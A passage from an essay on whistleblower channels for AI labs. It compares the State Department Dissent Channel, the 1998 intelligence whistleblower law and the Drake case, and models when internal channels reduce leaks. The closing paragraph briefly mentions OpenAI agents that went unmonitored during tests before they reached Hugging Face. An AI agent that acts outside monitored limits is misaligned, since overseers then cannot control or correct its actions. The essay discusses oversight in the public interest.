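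The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This now matters at Anthropic, because its shares trade publicly and false statements about safety could mislead investors. Whistleblowers can also receive a reward under securities law. The federal AI bill offers no reward, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, while a proposal before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines.

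### The Dissent Channel and the 1998 intelligence law

The best-known official route for disagreement is the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections to policy without going through their superiors. The policy planning staff must pass the messages to the department's leaders and give a substantive reply, normally within 60 working days. Department rules forbid retaliation.

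Diplomats used the channel 123 times in its first four decades, about three times a year in a department of many thousands. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent one of the first messages in April 1971. Twenty Americans there had signed it to protest their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon did not change his policy, and the government recalled Blood.

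A message sent in July 2021 was received somewhat better. Twenty-three members of the embassy staff in Kabul warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and the Afghan forces might collapse, and urged the department to start evacuation flights early. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and the department answered it. The next day, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but officials had already planned these, so the message did not prompt them. Kabul fell on 15 August, before most of the people at risk had left.

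The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers factual complaints more than policy disagreements. An employee or contractor with an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

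Between 1999 and 2009, employees made ten complaints under this law. Inspectors general found four of them credible, and three of the ten complainants alleged reprisals. The number of complaints may be low partly because the law, despite its name, did not protect employees against retaliation. President Obama added some protection by directive in 2012, and Congress followed in 2014.

The law had its largest effect in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the advice of the Justice Department. Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed. Two days later, the White House released military aid it had been withholding from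 Ukraine, and by the end of the month Congress and the public had the text of the complaint. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

In that case, the person who received the complaint had a legal deadline and could also report to Congress, so the acting director could delay the complaint but not suppress it. Blood's message went only to the officials whose policy he was criticising. SB 53 gives labs a weaker version of the first arrangement. Directors see internal reports every quarter, and the company cannot choose which ones they see, but a quarter is a long time during a security incident.

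### Does a lawful route reduce leaks?

Labs might accept such channels more readily if the channels prevented leaks, but the evidence from government is mixed. Most of the State Department's dissent messages seem to have stayed private for years. Several with many signatures leaked quickly, however, including one by 51 diplomats on Syria in 2016 and one by about 1,000 on the 2017 travel ban. The 1998 law did not stop Manning or Snowden from leaking, and as a contractor Snowden lacked the protection against reprisals that employees had just received.

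Thomas Drake's case suggests how reporting a concern lawfully can end in a leak. From 2002, Drake, a senior NSA official, helped a Pentagon inspector general investigate waste in a surveillance programme. The report supported much of the complaint about waste, but it was classified, and the agency kept the programme going until 2006. Meanwhile, Drake contacted a newspaper reporter. The government prosecuted him under the Espionage Act, then dropped the serious charges in 2011.

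Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports by employees of listed American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The study did not measure leaks, and companies that encourage reports may be better run in other ways, but the finding counts against the fear that frequent internal reporting is a sign of trouble.

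A channel for raising concerns could also increase leaks if it disappoints most of the people who use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of employees with a serious concern would go to the press if no channel existed. Of those who use a channel, 2% leak if they get a satisfactory answer, and 20% leak if they don't, because they have tried the proper route and seen it fail. The channel then reduces leaks by its users only if it gives more than about 56% of them a satisfactory answer. An answer can satisfy an employee who loses the argument, provided someone with authority has examined the evidence and explained the decision.

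Reporters later saw the messages in which OpenAI's executives put speed ahead of the two employees' warning about monitoring. It is not known who supplied the messages, or whether an independent review of the warning would have kept them inside the company. But such a review might have led OpenAI to monitor the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face.
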